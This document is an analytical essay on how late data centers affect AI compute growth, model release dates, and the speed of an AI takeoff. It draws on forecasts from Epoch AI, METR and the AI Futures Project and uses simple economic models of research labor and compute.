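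| Investment in compute | What sets the wait | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Renting chips | Almost none |
| $30 million to $1 billion | Buying chips | About 6 months |
| $3 billion | Building a data center | 1–2 years |
| $10–30 billion | Building a very large data center or power plant | 2–3 years |
| $30 billion | Upgrading a chip factory | About 2 years |
| $300 billion | Building an advanced chip factory | 4–5 years |

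Lead time rises from almost nothing at $30 million to about four and a half years at $300 billion. That range spans four tenfold increases, so each one adds roughly a year, which is the rule Edelman and Ho use.

They estimate that OpenAI had more than $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, growing about 2.2-fold a year. A trillion dollars is 67 times as much. At that pace OpenAI would get there in

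ln 67 ÷ ln 2.2 ≈ 5.3 years,

or late 2030 if the count starts in mid-2025. Edelman and Ho expect longer lead times to push the date to around 2035.

The date of 2035 makes sense only if the delays accumulate, with each round of investment waiting for the one before it. If each tenfold increase added just one year, the trillion-dollar cluster would be 1.8 years late and arrive in 2032, because a 67-fold increase is 1.8 factors of ten.

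One way to reconstruct the calculation is to treat each 2.2-fold increase as a round that now takes a year. A 2.2-fold increase is about 0.34 of a factor of ten, so each round takes 0.34 years longer than the last. Over 5.3 rounds, the total is approximately

5.3 + 0.34 × 5.3² ÷ 2 ≈ 10.1 years,

which gives the second half of 2035.

The essay is also inconsistent about the extra lead time for each tenfold increase. It first gives "around a year", but a later passage implies a best guess of eight months, with four months also plausible. The choice of figure matters less than whether the rounds overlap.

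| Extra lead time per tenfold increase | Delay if rounds overlap | Delay if each round waits for the last |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.8 years | 4.8 years |
| 8 months | 1.2 years | 3.2 years |
| 4 months | 0.6 years | 1.6 years |

The most pessimistic case is close to the earlier slowdown example. Reaching a trillion dollars in 10.1 years means growth of about 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.2-fold. Epoch AI says AI chips have historically become about 30 percent more cost-effective each year. With that gain, computing capacity would grow about twofold a year instead of 2.9-fold. But the slowdown would be gradual, so milestones in the next year or two would be delayed less than the example suggests.

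Developers have not waited between rounds. OpenAI had several Stargate sites under construction at once, and Anthropic's suppliers were arranging finance for capacity due in 2028 long before any of it had earned anything. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) shows how quickly spending can rise despite longer lead times. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and was spending at a yearly rate of nearly $40 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That is almost two tenfold increases in about three years, which should have added nearly two years to its lead times.

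Anthropic avoided much of that wait by renting from companies that had already started building and by taking a larger share of the world's compute. The lead-time argument is therefore more convincing for the whole industry than for a single developer. The recent dip in the growth of world compute fits the argument, though a lull between chip generations could also explain it.

Edelman and Ho themselves list ways to shorten the wait. A developer can apply for permits before it has financing, and xAI finished its first Memphis site in 122 days rather than the more typical one or two years. Investors might also learn to predict returns without waiting for a finished product. Even if total compute grows more slowly, developers could keep increasing the size of training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by giving them a larger share of that compute.

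### Compute and time horizons in 2026

Neither model has been properly tested, because compute growth at the leading developers had not clearly slowed by late 2026. Josh You finds that spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, up from about $16 billion in 2025. Edelman and Ho's trend of 2.2-fold growth would have given about $35 billion, even before allowing for longer lead times.

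Time horizons have grown faster than the old relationship predicts. The first three columns of the table come from new estimates that METR (2026) published in January, based on a larger set of tasks. The last column shows how fast compute would have had to grow to explain each rate, assuming the 2019–2025 trend corresponded to fourfold growth in compute.

| Models included | Doubling time | Yearly growth in time horizon | Compute growth the model would require |
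|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6-fold | 4-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 6.9-fold | 8-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 17-fold | 21-fold |

No leading developer is known to have increased its total compute 8-fold a year over those periods, let alone 21-fold. Either the relationship between compute and time horizon has changed, or something other than compute has also contributed to progress.

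Some of the apparent acceleration may come from the tests. Changing the set of tasks alone shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Human testers had also completed only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, so METR estimated the length of the rest.

Later results still point to faster growth. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* calculates that the 2019–2025 trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, but Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours in February. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, for which Metavert gives at least 16 hours, with a range of 8.5 to 55. The seven-month trend, starting from Opus 4.5 in November, would have given about 9 hours, just inside that range. So on its own the result is weak evidence of faster growth, but it agrees with the others. METR has seen no sign that growth is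 slowing, although its tasks can no longer measure the best models well.

If time horizons are already this long, a slowdown in 2028 would mostly affect milestones harder than one-month tasks. Going from 16 hours to one month of work (167 hours) takes about 3.4 doublings. Starting in May 2026, AI would reach one-month tasks at 50 percent reliability in spring 2028 with a seven-month doubling time, or in summer 2027 at METR's rate since 2023. Either date is before or near the start of the slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues projected, so most of the four-year delay to this milestone would disappear.

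When progress is faster, the same slip also causes a larger shortfall in what AI can do on a given date. If the time horizon doubles every seven months, a four-month slip leaves it a third shorter than planned on any later date. If it doubles every 131 days, the slip leaves it nearly half shorter. In both cases, the milestone is at most four months late.

### Why progress sped up

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) has the most direct evidence on the cause of the acceleration, although Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarizes the results. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyzed the benchmarks. METR was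 confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason, and it tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80 percent of the current acceleration.

New training methods are another possible explanation. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, around the time it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If AI assistance were the main cause, it would be odd for OpenAI to have sped up by a similar amount before AI could help much with research. The later speedup may therefore have come from Anthropic's own shift to large-scale reasoning training. Such a shift could speed up progress without making compute less important, in which case a compute delay would still matter about as much as the original model suggests.

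In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that METR gave AI too much credit for the acceleration. Researchers who work faster can make use of more experiments, so Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand its research compute at the same time. Accounting for the added compute brings AI's share below 50 percent. This is consistent with METR's finding about training compute, because experiments use compute too. If Tadepalli is right, late data centers would remove one of the things that made the acceleration possible.

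Compute may also affect how much algorithmic improvements help, which Whitfill and colleagues leave out. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, found that some improvements save more compute the larger the training run. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute to reach a modest level of accuracy and 29 times as much to reach a higher level.

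They attribute 88 percent of the gains they could account for up to 2023 (on a logarithmic scale) to improvements of this kind. If training runs stopped growing, measured algorithmic progress would slow even if researchers ran as many experiments as before. However, their experiments used tiny models with at most 29 million parameters, so the 2023 figure relies on a long extrapolation.

The most important objection to the original model is that algorithmic progress also depends on research labor. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues find that if the number of human researchers keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth reduces time-horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. But AI can increase the amount of research labor much faster than hiring can. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates very roughly that doubling Anthropic's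 overall progress would require AI to make its researchers about ten times as productive.

Suppose labor grows tenfold in a year and compute fourfold. Halving compute growth would then reduce time-horizon growth by about 28 percent under the appendix's formula, or 31 percent with Tadepalli's slightly different weights for labor and compute. Each doubling of the time horizon would take about 1.4 times as long, compared with 1.8 times when the calculation includes only human researchers. The calculation assumes labor can partly replace experiments. If researchers already have more ideas than they can test, extra labor would help much less and a compute shortage would slow progress more.

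## What developers do when a site is late

A delay in a developer's total compute can delay its models, but one late site doesn't always reduce that total by much. Developers can rent chips elsewhere, move compute from other uses, train across several sites or get more work out of the chips they have. How well this works depends largely on the share of the developer's compute that the late site was meant to supply.

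### How large one site is for its user

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew from about 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2023 to 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. That was 10 to 15 percent of the AI compute then operating worldwide. xAI had perhaps 600,000 to 700,000. These totals exclude the chips that cloud companies use to serve a developer's models to their own customers, which might raise OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures by a quarter.

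The compute available to developers inside large companies is harder to measure. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but roughly half of its machine-learning compute went to its cloud business. Google DeepMind shared the rest with uses such as recommendations. Meta owned about a tenth of the world's AI compute, and in mid-2025 it used around half of its compute to choose posts and advertisements. Both companies could in principle move chips from these businesses to AI research, which OpenAI and Anthropic can't do.

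Some outside forecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of 2026. A site the size of Abilene, with 1.2 gigawatts, would then be about a fifth of OpenAI's capacity. Two years earlier, it would have been twice what OpenAI used in total. As developers grow, a delay at a site of a given size matters less, although the sites are growing too.

### Taking compute from users or research

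If a developer has a fifth less compute than it planned for but still serves every customer as planned, the whole loss falls on research and development. OpenAI, which used about half its compute for research in 2025, would lose 40 percent of its research compute. Anthropic would lose about 30 percent, because it devotes around two-thirds to research.

Protecting research instead would mean cutting service by 40 percent at OpenAI and 60 percent at Anthropic. Few companies would do that for long, since customers can switch to a competitor. A final training run is much easier to protect because it uses so little of the total compute, but postponing experiments to make room for it may delay the next model.

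Usage limits are the most visible sign of this rationing. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announced in May 2026 that the company was doubling the five-hour limits on its coding tool for paying subscribers, ending a peak-hour reduction, and raising the limits for software that calls its largest models. Anthropic credited its new compute deals for all three changes, so a lack of compute had evidently been restricting its service.

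It's unclear from the announcement whether research was also short of compute. The shortage had more to do with demand than with late buildings. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, and no construction schedule drawn up a year earlier would have allowed for that growth.

### Renting somebody else's site

Anthropic's deal with SpaceX, the parent company of SpaceXAI, shows how quickly a developer can replace a missing site. Anthropic rented all of Colossus 1, with more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 Nvidia chips, and expected access within a month. It also rented part of Colossus 2. *Beyond rockets and satellites, SpaceX is quietly building an AI compute business* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) puts the total at roughly 325,000 chips for $1.25 billion a month.

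The compute Anthropic rented was expensive. Epoch AI estimates that Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. If the other 105,000 chips are the newer kind installed at Colossus 2, worth about 2.53 H100s each, Anthropic rented around 566,000 H100-equivalents for $15 billion a year, or $26,500 each. OpenAI spent about $16 billion in 2025 on compute that averaged perhaps 900,000 H100-equivalents, or about $18,000 each. On these figures, Anthropic paid roughly 50 percent more per H100-equivalent. Chip rental prices had risen about 30 percent across the market in early 2026, which would explain more than half of the difference.

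At Anthropic's price, 15 months of rent would cover what it cost to build the same capacity at Colossus 2. Renting makes sense to get through a delay of a few months, but it's a poor substitute for a site that never opens.

SpaceX had capacity to rent partly because it had struggled to use Colossus 1 itself. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that engineers had communication delays when connecting the site to two campuses more than ten miles away. An aging network and a mixture of chip generations made the problem worse. In a synchronized training run, faster chips have to wait for slower ones. These problems matter less for serving users, because separate groups of chips can answer separate requests. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic uses Colossus 1 for that purpose.

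This gives a developer more options when its new training site is late. It can rent chips that would be poor for training, use them to serve its users, and free better chips for research. In this case, renting probably also increased the useful work done worldwide, because Anthropic could use chips that SpaceX couldn't use well. If the owner would have used the chips anyway, renting only moves the shortage to another company.

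Developers can also lose compute they rent. By late 2026 Anthropic had two agreements with SpaceX, costing about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, calculates that either side could give 90 days' notice from January 2027 on one agreement and from March on the other, so Anthropic could lose all of this capacity by the end of May. Anthropic's 5-gigawatt agreement with Google and Broadcom only begins to deliver in 2027. If those sites were late and SpaceX ended its agreements, Anthropic would have to find other compute to use until the sites opened.

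### The Abilene expansion

A developer can also give up a site that someone else can still use. OpenAI had planned to expand its Abilene campus from 1.2 to 2.1 gigawatts. Bloomberg's *Oracle and OpenAI End Plans to Expand Flagship Data Center* (March 2026) reported that the companies had dropped the plan after long negotiations over financing and OpenAI's changing needs. According to Tom's Hardware, Sachin Katti, who ran OpenAI's compute expansion, said of the campus that the company had "considered expanding it further" but preferred to put the capacity elsewhere.

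Meta considered leasing the land, with Nvidia's help. Three weeks after the Bloomberg report, Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft would take it and add two buildings and an on-site power plant. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* projects that the site will have 672 megawatts of IT power and about 1.48 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2027, nearly as much compute as OpenAI had in total two years earlier. A tracker that recorded the expansion as canceled in March because OpenAI had dropped it would have underestimated the future supply of compute.

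OpenAI may still get the capacity later than it would have at Abilene. In April, Epoch AI projected that five of the other six US Stargate sites would be complete at the end of 2028, a year after Microsoft's new site. Their first buildings should open well before that, so OpenAI's delay is probably less than a year, and there may be no delay at all.

### Training one model at several sites

A developer whose largest site is late may still have enough chips in total, spread over several sites. The usual way to use them for one training run is data parallelism, in which each site holds a complete copy of the model and processes part of every batch of data. Each site uses its part to calculate a gradient, which specifies how much to change each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers). The sites then exchange and combine their gradients and make the same changes to every copy, so the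 copies stay identical when the next batch starts.

Chips may sit idle until the exchange finishes. Mark Russinovich, a senior Microsoft engineer, explains in Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* that one slow link can leave all the other chips idle. The network must therefore have short enough delays and carry enough data each second (its bandwidth).

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes an extreme hypothetical case, with 10 gigawatts of data centers at 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by a 4,800-kilometer ring of optical fiber. Together they would train a model with 72 trillion parameters on 2,000 trillion tokens in 100 days.

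The time available for each exchange depends on the batch size. Very large batches waste compute, because beyond a certain size extra data barely improves the gradient. Epoch AI extrapolates that this size would be about 1.1 billion tokens. At that batch size, the run would need about 1.8 million updates, one every 4.8 seconds. Each exchange would have to finish in about a quarter of a second to add no more than 5 percent to the training time.

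Distance uses up little of that. Light in fiber takes about 5 microseconds per kilometer, so a signal gets around the whole ring in 24 milliseconds. Most of the time goes into sending the gradient itself. At 16 bits per parameter, over a link that carries 6 petabits (6 × 10¹⁵ bits) a second, it takes

72 × 10¹² × 16 ÷ (6 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 0.19 seconds.

Adding the 24 milliseconds of travel brings the total to about 0.22 seconds, just within the limit. Even if all calculation had to stop during the exchange, the run would take at most five extra days.

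Six petabits a second is 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a major transatlantic cable. Epoch AI estimates that the fiber and switches would cost only $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers. Getting permits for fiber across many states would probably be a bigger obstacle than the cost, and each added link could fail, so Epoch AI expects developers to fill large single sites first.

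Developers can also exchange data less often. In DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, each group of chips trains on its own for many steps and then shares the accumulated change. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) describes a version in which the groups don't have to wait for one another. In a simulation with eight data centers, this version needed 0.84 gigabits a second, compared with 198 for ordinary data parallelism. The team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second, which existing connections can often provide.

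The models averaged 64.1 percent on a set of benchmarks, compared with 64.4 percent for conventionally trained ones. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) also found that the method didn't make later stages of training less effective. But the models had only 12 billion parameters, while some leading models have trillions, and the slight loss of quality could grow or vanish at a larger size.

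Companies have used far more chips over shorter distances. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026), by Meta engineers and academic collaborators, reports that Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 chips in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 spread over several. Only 11.3 percent of the network traffic went between buildings, because the designers kept the most demanding exchanges inside each one. Nearly all messages between buildings arrived within 85 microseconds. Meta wants to use millions of chips in its next runs, and the paper warns that links between regions more than 200 kilometers apart may have delays of up to several milliseconds and much less bandwidth per chip.

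| Developer | What it has done | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Trained Llama 4 on more than 100,000 chips | Separate buildings, probably around 10 km apart |
| Google | Trained Gemini 2.5 across several buildings | Nearby |
| Nvidia | Tested training of a 340-billion-parameter model at two sites | About 1,000 km |
| Google DeepMind | Trained a 12-billion-parameter model with Decoupled DiLoCo | Four US regions |
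| Microsoft | Built a dedicated network between its Fairwater sites | About 1,100 km |

Microsoft's network is the most ambitious attempt to do this with very large sites. It joins Fairwater in Wisconsin to the Atlanta site, roughly 700 miles away according to GeekWire. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) says the company added more than 120,000 miles of fiber in a year because large training jobs were outgrowing the power and space at any one site. Microsoft announced the link in November 2025, but the first Wisconsin building wasn't operational until April 2026. The company's two announcements show a serious investment, but neither describes a model trained across both sites.

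By late 2026, the largest developers routinely trained models across nearby buildings, and training across regions had worked in tests. But training across sites is unlikely to make up for an unexpected delay, because the other sites need spare chips and the links between them must already be in place. SpaceX's trouble over a distance of ten miles suggests that a developer can't improvise multi-site training with older equipment.

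Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across sites. Chips at distant sites can run the model on tasks separately and send back only the results, while one site updates the model. As developers devote more of their compute to this kind of training, they depend less on a single enormous site.

### Getting more from existing chips

A developer that lacks a fifth of its planned chips can make up the shortfall if the rest do 25 percent more useful work, for example by raising utilization from 30 to 37.5 percent. Gains of that size are plausible, because in tests and simulations, software from Li and colleagues made training across buildings up to 65 percent faster than Meta's production settings. Decoupled DiLoCo can also combine two generations of Google's chips in one run, which would let a developer keep using older hardware while it waits for a new hall.

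These improvements mostly take engineers' time. Developers would have made most of them anyway, because they are worth having even when every site opens on schedule. They make up for a delay only to the extent that the delay prompts work that developers would not otherwise have done.

### Releases that waited for compute

OpenAI has said most clearly that a lack of compute delayed its products. When it released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had run out of GPUs, and subscribers to the cheaper paid plan had to wait about a week longer than those on the most expensive one. In April, after a new image generator drew far more users than expected, he warned that capacity problems would delay new releases. Both shortages affected a finished product that many people wanted to use at once, and Altman didn't blame either on a late data center.

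Grok 5 looks like a better example of a model delayed by construction. SpaceXAI planned to release it in the first quarter of 2026 and to train it at Colossus 2, which reached one gigawatt four months late. The company still hadn't released it by December 7, according to 凤凰网's *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026).

But Elon Musk doesn't blame a lack of compute in any of his statements in that article. He said that his engineers had spent six to eight months rewriting the software for training and running models, and that the company planned to add 25 years of SpaceX's data. He also said in April that Colossus 2 was training seven models at once, two of them with 6 and 10 trillion parameters, but he hadn't specified which would become Grok 5. The software rewrite is the closest he comes to giving a reason for the delay, though the article doesn't quote him as saying that the rewrite caused it.

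The site's record also suggests a shortage of compute was a minor cause. The first section of Colossus 2 opened in October 2025 with 278,000 H100-equivalents. At 30 percent utilization, they could have performed 1.4 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, nearly three times the compute used to train Grok 4. A run of that size could have finished by the end of January 2026.

With Colossus 1 and a full gigawatt at Colossus 2, the company would have had about 1.4 million H100-equivalents from February. It lacked 59 percent of that for about two months and 39 percent for another two. If research slowed in proportion, the company lost about two months of work. A run that needed the whole gigawatt would have started four months late. Either way, the construction delay can't account for most of a wait that has already passed eight months.

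SpaceX then rented out chips that it could have used for Grok. Besides the Anthropic deals, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Google is renting about 110,000 chips from SpaceX for $920 million a month. Colossus 1 may have been unsuitable for training, but that doesn't explain why SpaceX let Anthropic use part of Colossus 2. A developer that was short of chips for its main model would be unlikely to rent them out unless it badly needed the money.

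### Bigger models and better ones

The industry's record in 2025 also suggests a weaker link between large new sites and new capabilities. Grok 4 may have used more compute in total than GPT-4.5, but no training run clearly used far more. Even so, the best measured time horizon more than doubled between April and November.

Compute still mattered. Much of what OpenAI added during the year went into experiments, reinforcement learning and serving users. This suggests that developers got more from many medium-sized uses of compute than from one enormous run. If so, a late site harms them by reducing their total compute, which they can partly replace, rather than by making a particular model impossible to train. That could change if very large runs become worthwhile again, and the 10-trillion-parameter model at Colossus 2 suggests that some developers expect them to.

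### How much of a slip reaches the release date

When a site is late, a developer with many suppliers will probably see its releases delayed by less than a third as long, and often by too little to notice. If OpenAI lost a fifth of its compute for four months, kept serving its users in full and rented no replacement, it would lose about 1.6 months of research. Anthropic would lose about 1.2 months. Renting half of the missing compute would halve these losses. These figures are based on progress falling in proportion to research compute, so they are too high if managers cut the least useful experiments first.

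Actual delays have usually involved less than a fifth of a large developer's compute. The last two buildings at Abilene, which came about four months late, together have 294 megawatts of facility power. That is 5 to 7 percent of what OpenAI probably had in the second half of 2026, so the delay set its research back by two or three weeks at most.

A developer that depends on one site is much more exposed to delays. If the site is late, the developer's next model could be delayed by half as long or more, as the estimate for Colossus 2 implies, or by the full length if the training run needs the entire site. Smaller developers may also be unable to pay the prices Anthropic paid for rented chips.

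Workarounds for a late site are much less effective when every site is late. If all sites are three months late while capacity grows 2.6-fold a year, the world has about a fifth less compute than planned, and developers can't make up the shortfall by renting. They could protect research by turning customers away, but few could afford to do so for long. A general delay would therefore eventually push back release dates by most of its length, unlike a delay at a single site.

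## What infrastructure delays mean for takeoff speed

If data centers open late everywhere, AI will probably take longer to reach the point where it can do AI research by itself, but it won't necessarily improve more slowly after that. The AI Futures Project's adjusted version of *AI 2027* has AI fully automating coding in mid-2028 and reaching superintelligence in mid-2030. If everything that goes into AI research slipped by six months, both dates would move by six months and takeoff would still last two years.

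Infrastructure delays change the length of takeoff only if they change the conditions for AI research during takeoff. Developers might have fewer chips than planned when their algorithms reach a given quality, or their chip supply might grow more slowly during takeoff. Neither would matter much if AI could keep improving itself without new hardware.

### How AI research could feed on itself

In a software intelligence explosion, AI finds better algorithms that make it more capable, so it can find the next improvements sooner. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so each new one takes more work.

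Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe the balance with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1 percent change in another. Let A be the efficiency of algorithms, Ȧ the rate at which researchers improve it, and C the capability of AI models. With compute and human staff held fixed, progress accelerates if

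ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1.

The term ε(Ȧ, A) covers the direct effect of past progress, including how much harder new improvements have become to find. The product covers the help from AI, which is how much capability rises with better algorithms multiplied by how much research speeds up with capability. The threshold is 1 because the growth rate of algorithms is Ȧ ÷ A. If the total is 1.1, doubling A multiplies Ȧ by 2.14, so the growth rate rises by about 7 percent. If the total is 0.9, the explosion fizzles out because the growth rate falls by about 7 percent with each doubling.

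Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI research is still below the threshold at which progress would accelerate by itself. To reach it, each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures AI capability by combining scores from many benchmarks, would have to make AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest a gain of about 9 percent per point since coding agents appeared. The calculation is rough, and the gain per point has been rising.

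Feedback below the threshold can still speed up research a lot. If feedback is 9/15 as strong as the threshold requires, each gain leads to a further gain 0.6 times as large, and the series 1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + … adds up to 2.5. Algorithms would eventually improve 2.5 times as fast as without AI's help, but only while staff and compute kept growing. A lasting slowdown in compute growth would therefore slow takeoff. Above the threshold, progress would keep accelerating even without new data centers.

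An acceleration could also start and then stop. AI is probably better at improving some parts of the training process than others, especially where it can check results easily. If the low-level code that runs on the chips is already 50 percent efficient, for example, AI can at most double its speed. After that, progress depends on the parts where AI helps less.

### Whether experiments need more chips

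The main objection to a software intelligence explosion is that researchers have to test their ideas on chips. A million AI researchers sharing today's hardware might spend most of their time waiting for results.

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, describes two approaches Tom Davidson has taken to takeoff speed. In 2023, he published one of the first formal models of AI takeoff, which divides AI research into tasks. In it, he considered how much more effective compute AI needs to go from automating 20 percent of those tasks to automating all of them. New chips supply some of that compute, so slower compute growth makes takeoff longer. In later work with Tom Houlden, Davidson estimated how far AI could improve with no extra compute, based mainly on how quickly developers have reduced the compute needed for a given level of performance.

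*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tries to settle the dispute over experiments with data, and refers readers to Davidson's summary of the dispute. More labor might make up for scarce compute if researchers designed experiments more carefully or learned more from small ones, but it would not help much if every good idea eventually needed a large test.

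The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily labor and compute can replace each other. When σ is above 1, labor can largely replace compute. When it is below 1, each is of limited use without the other, and at 0 they are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) changed their ratio of compute to staff between 2014 and 2024 as compute became cheaper relative to wages.

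Two versions of the model gave opposite answers. The version that counted raw compute estimated σ at 2.58. The other counted how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Those experiments needed more compute as the models grew, and this version estimated σ at −0.10. σ can't be negative in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

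If hardware stopped growing once AI could replace human researchers, an explosion would be possible with a σ of 2.58. It would happen if extra research effort sped up progress by more than improvements became harder to find (λ/β > 1 in the proportional-growth model). Whitfill and colleagues used an estimate of about 0.95 for OpenAI, which is just below that threshold, and the true value could easily be on either side. With a σ near zero, extra AI researchers would achieve almost nothing without more experiments. An explosion would then require improvements to become easier to find over time. Whitfill and Wu consider this fairly implausible, because it would mean human researchers alone could set off an explosion.

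Values between these extremes may be more realistic. The table shows how much total research effort rises when AI multiplies research labor and compute stays fixed, assuming labor and compute start with equal weight.

| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Labor × 10 | Labor × 100 | Labor × 1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (raw compute) | 4.6 | 35 | 330 | None |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | None |
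| 0.87 (the AI Futures Project's middle estimate) | 2.9 | 6.8 | 13 | About 100 |
| 0 (near-frontier experiments) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At 0.87, compute eventually limits research, but only after effort has risen about a hundredfold. Someone can therefore accept that fixed hardware rules out endless acceleration and still expect AI to become far more capable before reaching that limit.

Neither of Whitfill and Wu's estimates is reliable enough to rule out the other. They had only 27 observations, and they assumed that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate by Josh You that final training runs took only about 10 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, which suggests a very different ratio. Whitfill and Wu warn that the near-frontier estimate in particular could be badly wrong, because their assumption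 holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant. The raw-compute estimate has better data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

Until AI can do every research task, people may be a tighter limit than chips. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a ceiling on research capacity when AI can do only a share α of the tasks:

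ceiling = L ÷ (1 − α)^(1/(1 − s)),

where L is human labor and s is how well progress on one task can replace progress on another. If it can't at all (s = 0), automating 90 percent of tasks raises capacity at most tenfold, and automating 99 percent raises it at most a hundredfold, however much compute is available. Near that ceiling, a late data center would cost a developer very little.

### How two forecasting models treat compute

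The AI Futures Project's model, from December 2025, divides the path to superintelligence into three stages. AI first automates coding. It then matches the best human researchers in "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. Finally, it improves itself without needing human researchers. In the model, compute limits both the size of training runs and the supply of experiments. As coding gets easier, the supply of experiments becomes the bottleneck, so further gains in coding matter less.

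The fastest takeoffs in the model usually depend on research taste improving so quickly that each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed takes less time than the last, even without more compute or better coding. With the middle estimates, each doubling instead takes 20 percent longer than the one before. But doubling times shrink in 38 percent of simulations, and in 17 percent each doubling takes at most 0.7 times as long as the last.

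If the first doubling takes four months and each later doubling takes 0.7 times as long as the one before, five doublings take 11 months. If each takes 1.2 times as long, five doublings take 30 months, though growth in compute can shorten this. Some simulated takeoffs last only months. In others, the intelligence explosion stalls, and AI reaches superintelligence only after developers add more compute.

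The published results on slower growth cover when takeoff would start, but not how much longer it would last. When the project lowered its forecasts for both the leading developer's compute and its human staff, the predicted arrival of a "superhuman coder" moved back by about a year. Treating compute for experiments as a separate input to research added roughly another year.

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, which Thomas Kwa wrote in February 2026, reduces the AI Futures Project's 33 parameters to eight. Its main equation is

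S′ = (L ÷ (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β),

where S is the efficiency of algorithms and S′ the rate at which it improves, L is human staff, f is the share of research tasks that AI has automated, and C is compute. The exponents α and ζ measure how much labor and compute contribute, and β has the same meaning as before. Because people work only on the tasks that remain, automating half of them has the same effect as doubling the staff. The automated share f rises along an S-shaped curve as effective compute (C × S) grows.

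Kwa assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029 and about twofold in 2030, with growth then gradually slowing to 1.25-fold a year by 2058. The median simulation reaches 99 percent automation in the second half of 2032 according to Kwa's introduction, or in the middle of that year according to a later passage. The date depends most on how quickly improvements get harder to find and how quickly better AI turns into more automation. Kwa did not publish a run with slower compute growth.

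Running the equations with the middle value for every parameter gives 99 percent automation in early 2033, close to the published median. If compute only doubles each year until 2029 and everything else stays the same, AI reaches that level a little over a year later. The AI Futures Project found a similar delay, though its scenario also included slower growth in staff.

Kwa's model gives little information about takeoff. It leaves out superhuman research taste, assumes AI never automates the last fraction of research, and allows faster-than-exponential growth only if the inputs grow that way. Kwa notes that takeoff could be faster than the model predicts if AI's research taste makes development far more efficient.

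### Fewer chips, existing chips or a backlog

The argument that scarce compute slows takeoff is most convincing for a long takeoff. If compute doubles each year instead of growing 2.6-fold as expected, developers have 23 percent less than they expected after one year. After three years they have less than half, because compute has grown eightfold instead of 17.6-fold. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gives a 30 percent chance that AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence in under a year, and a 60 percent chance that it takes under three. The other 40 percent covers takeoffs that last longer or never finish, where new data centers would matter most.

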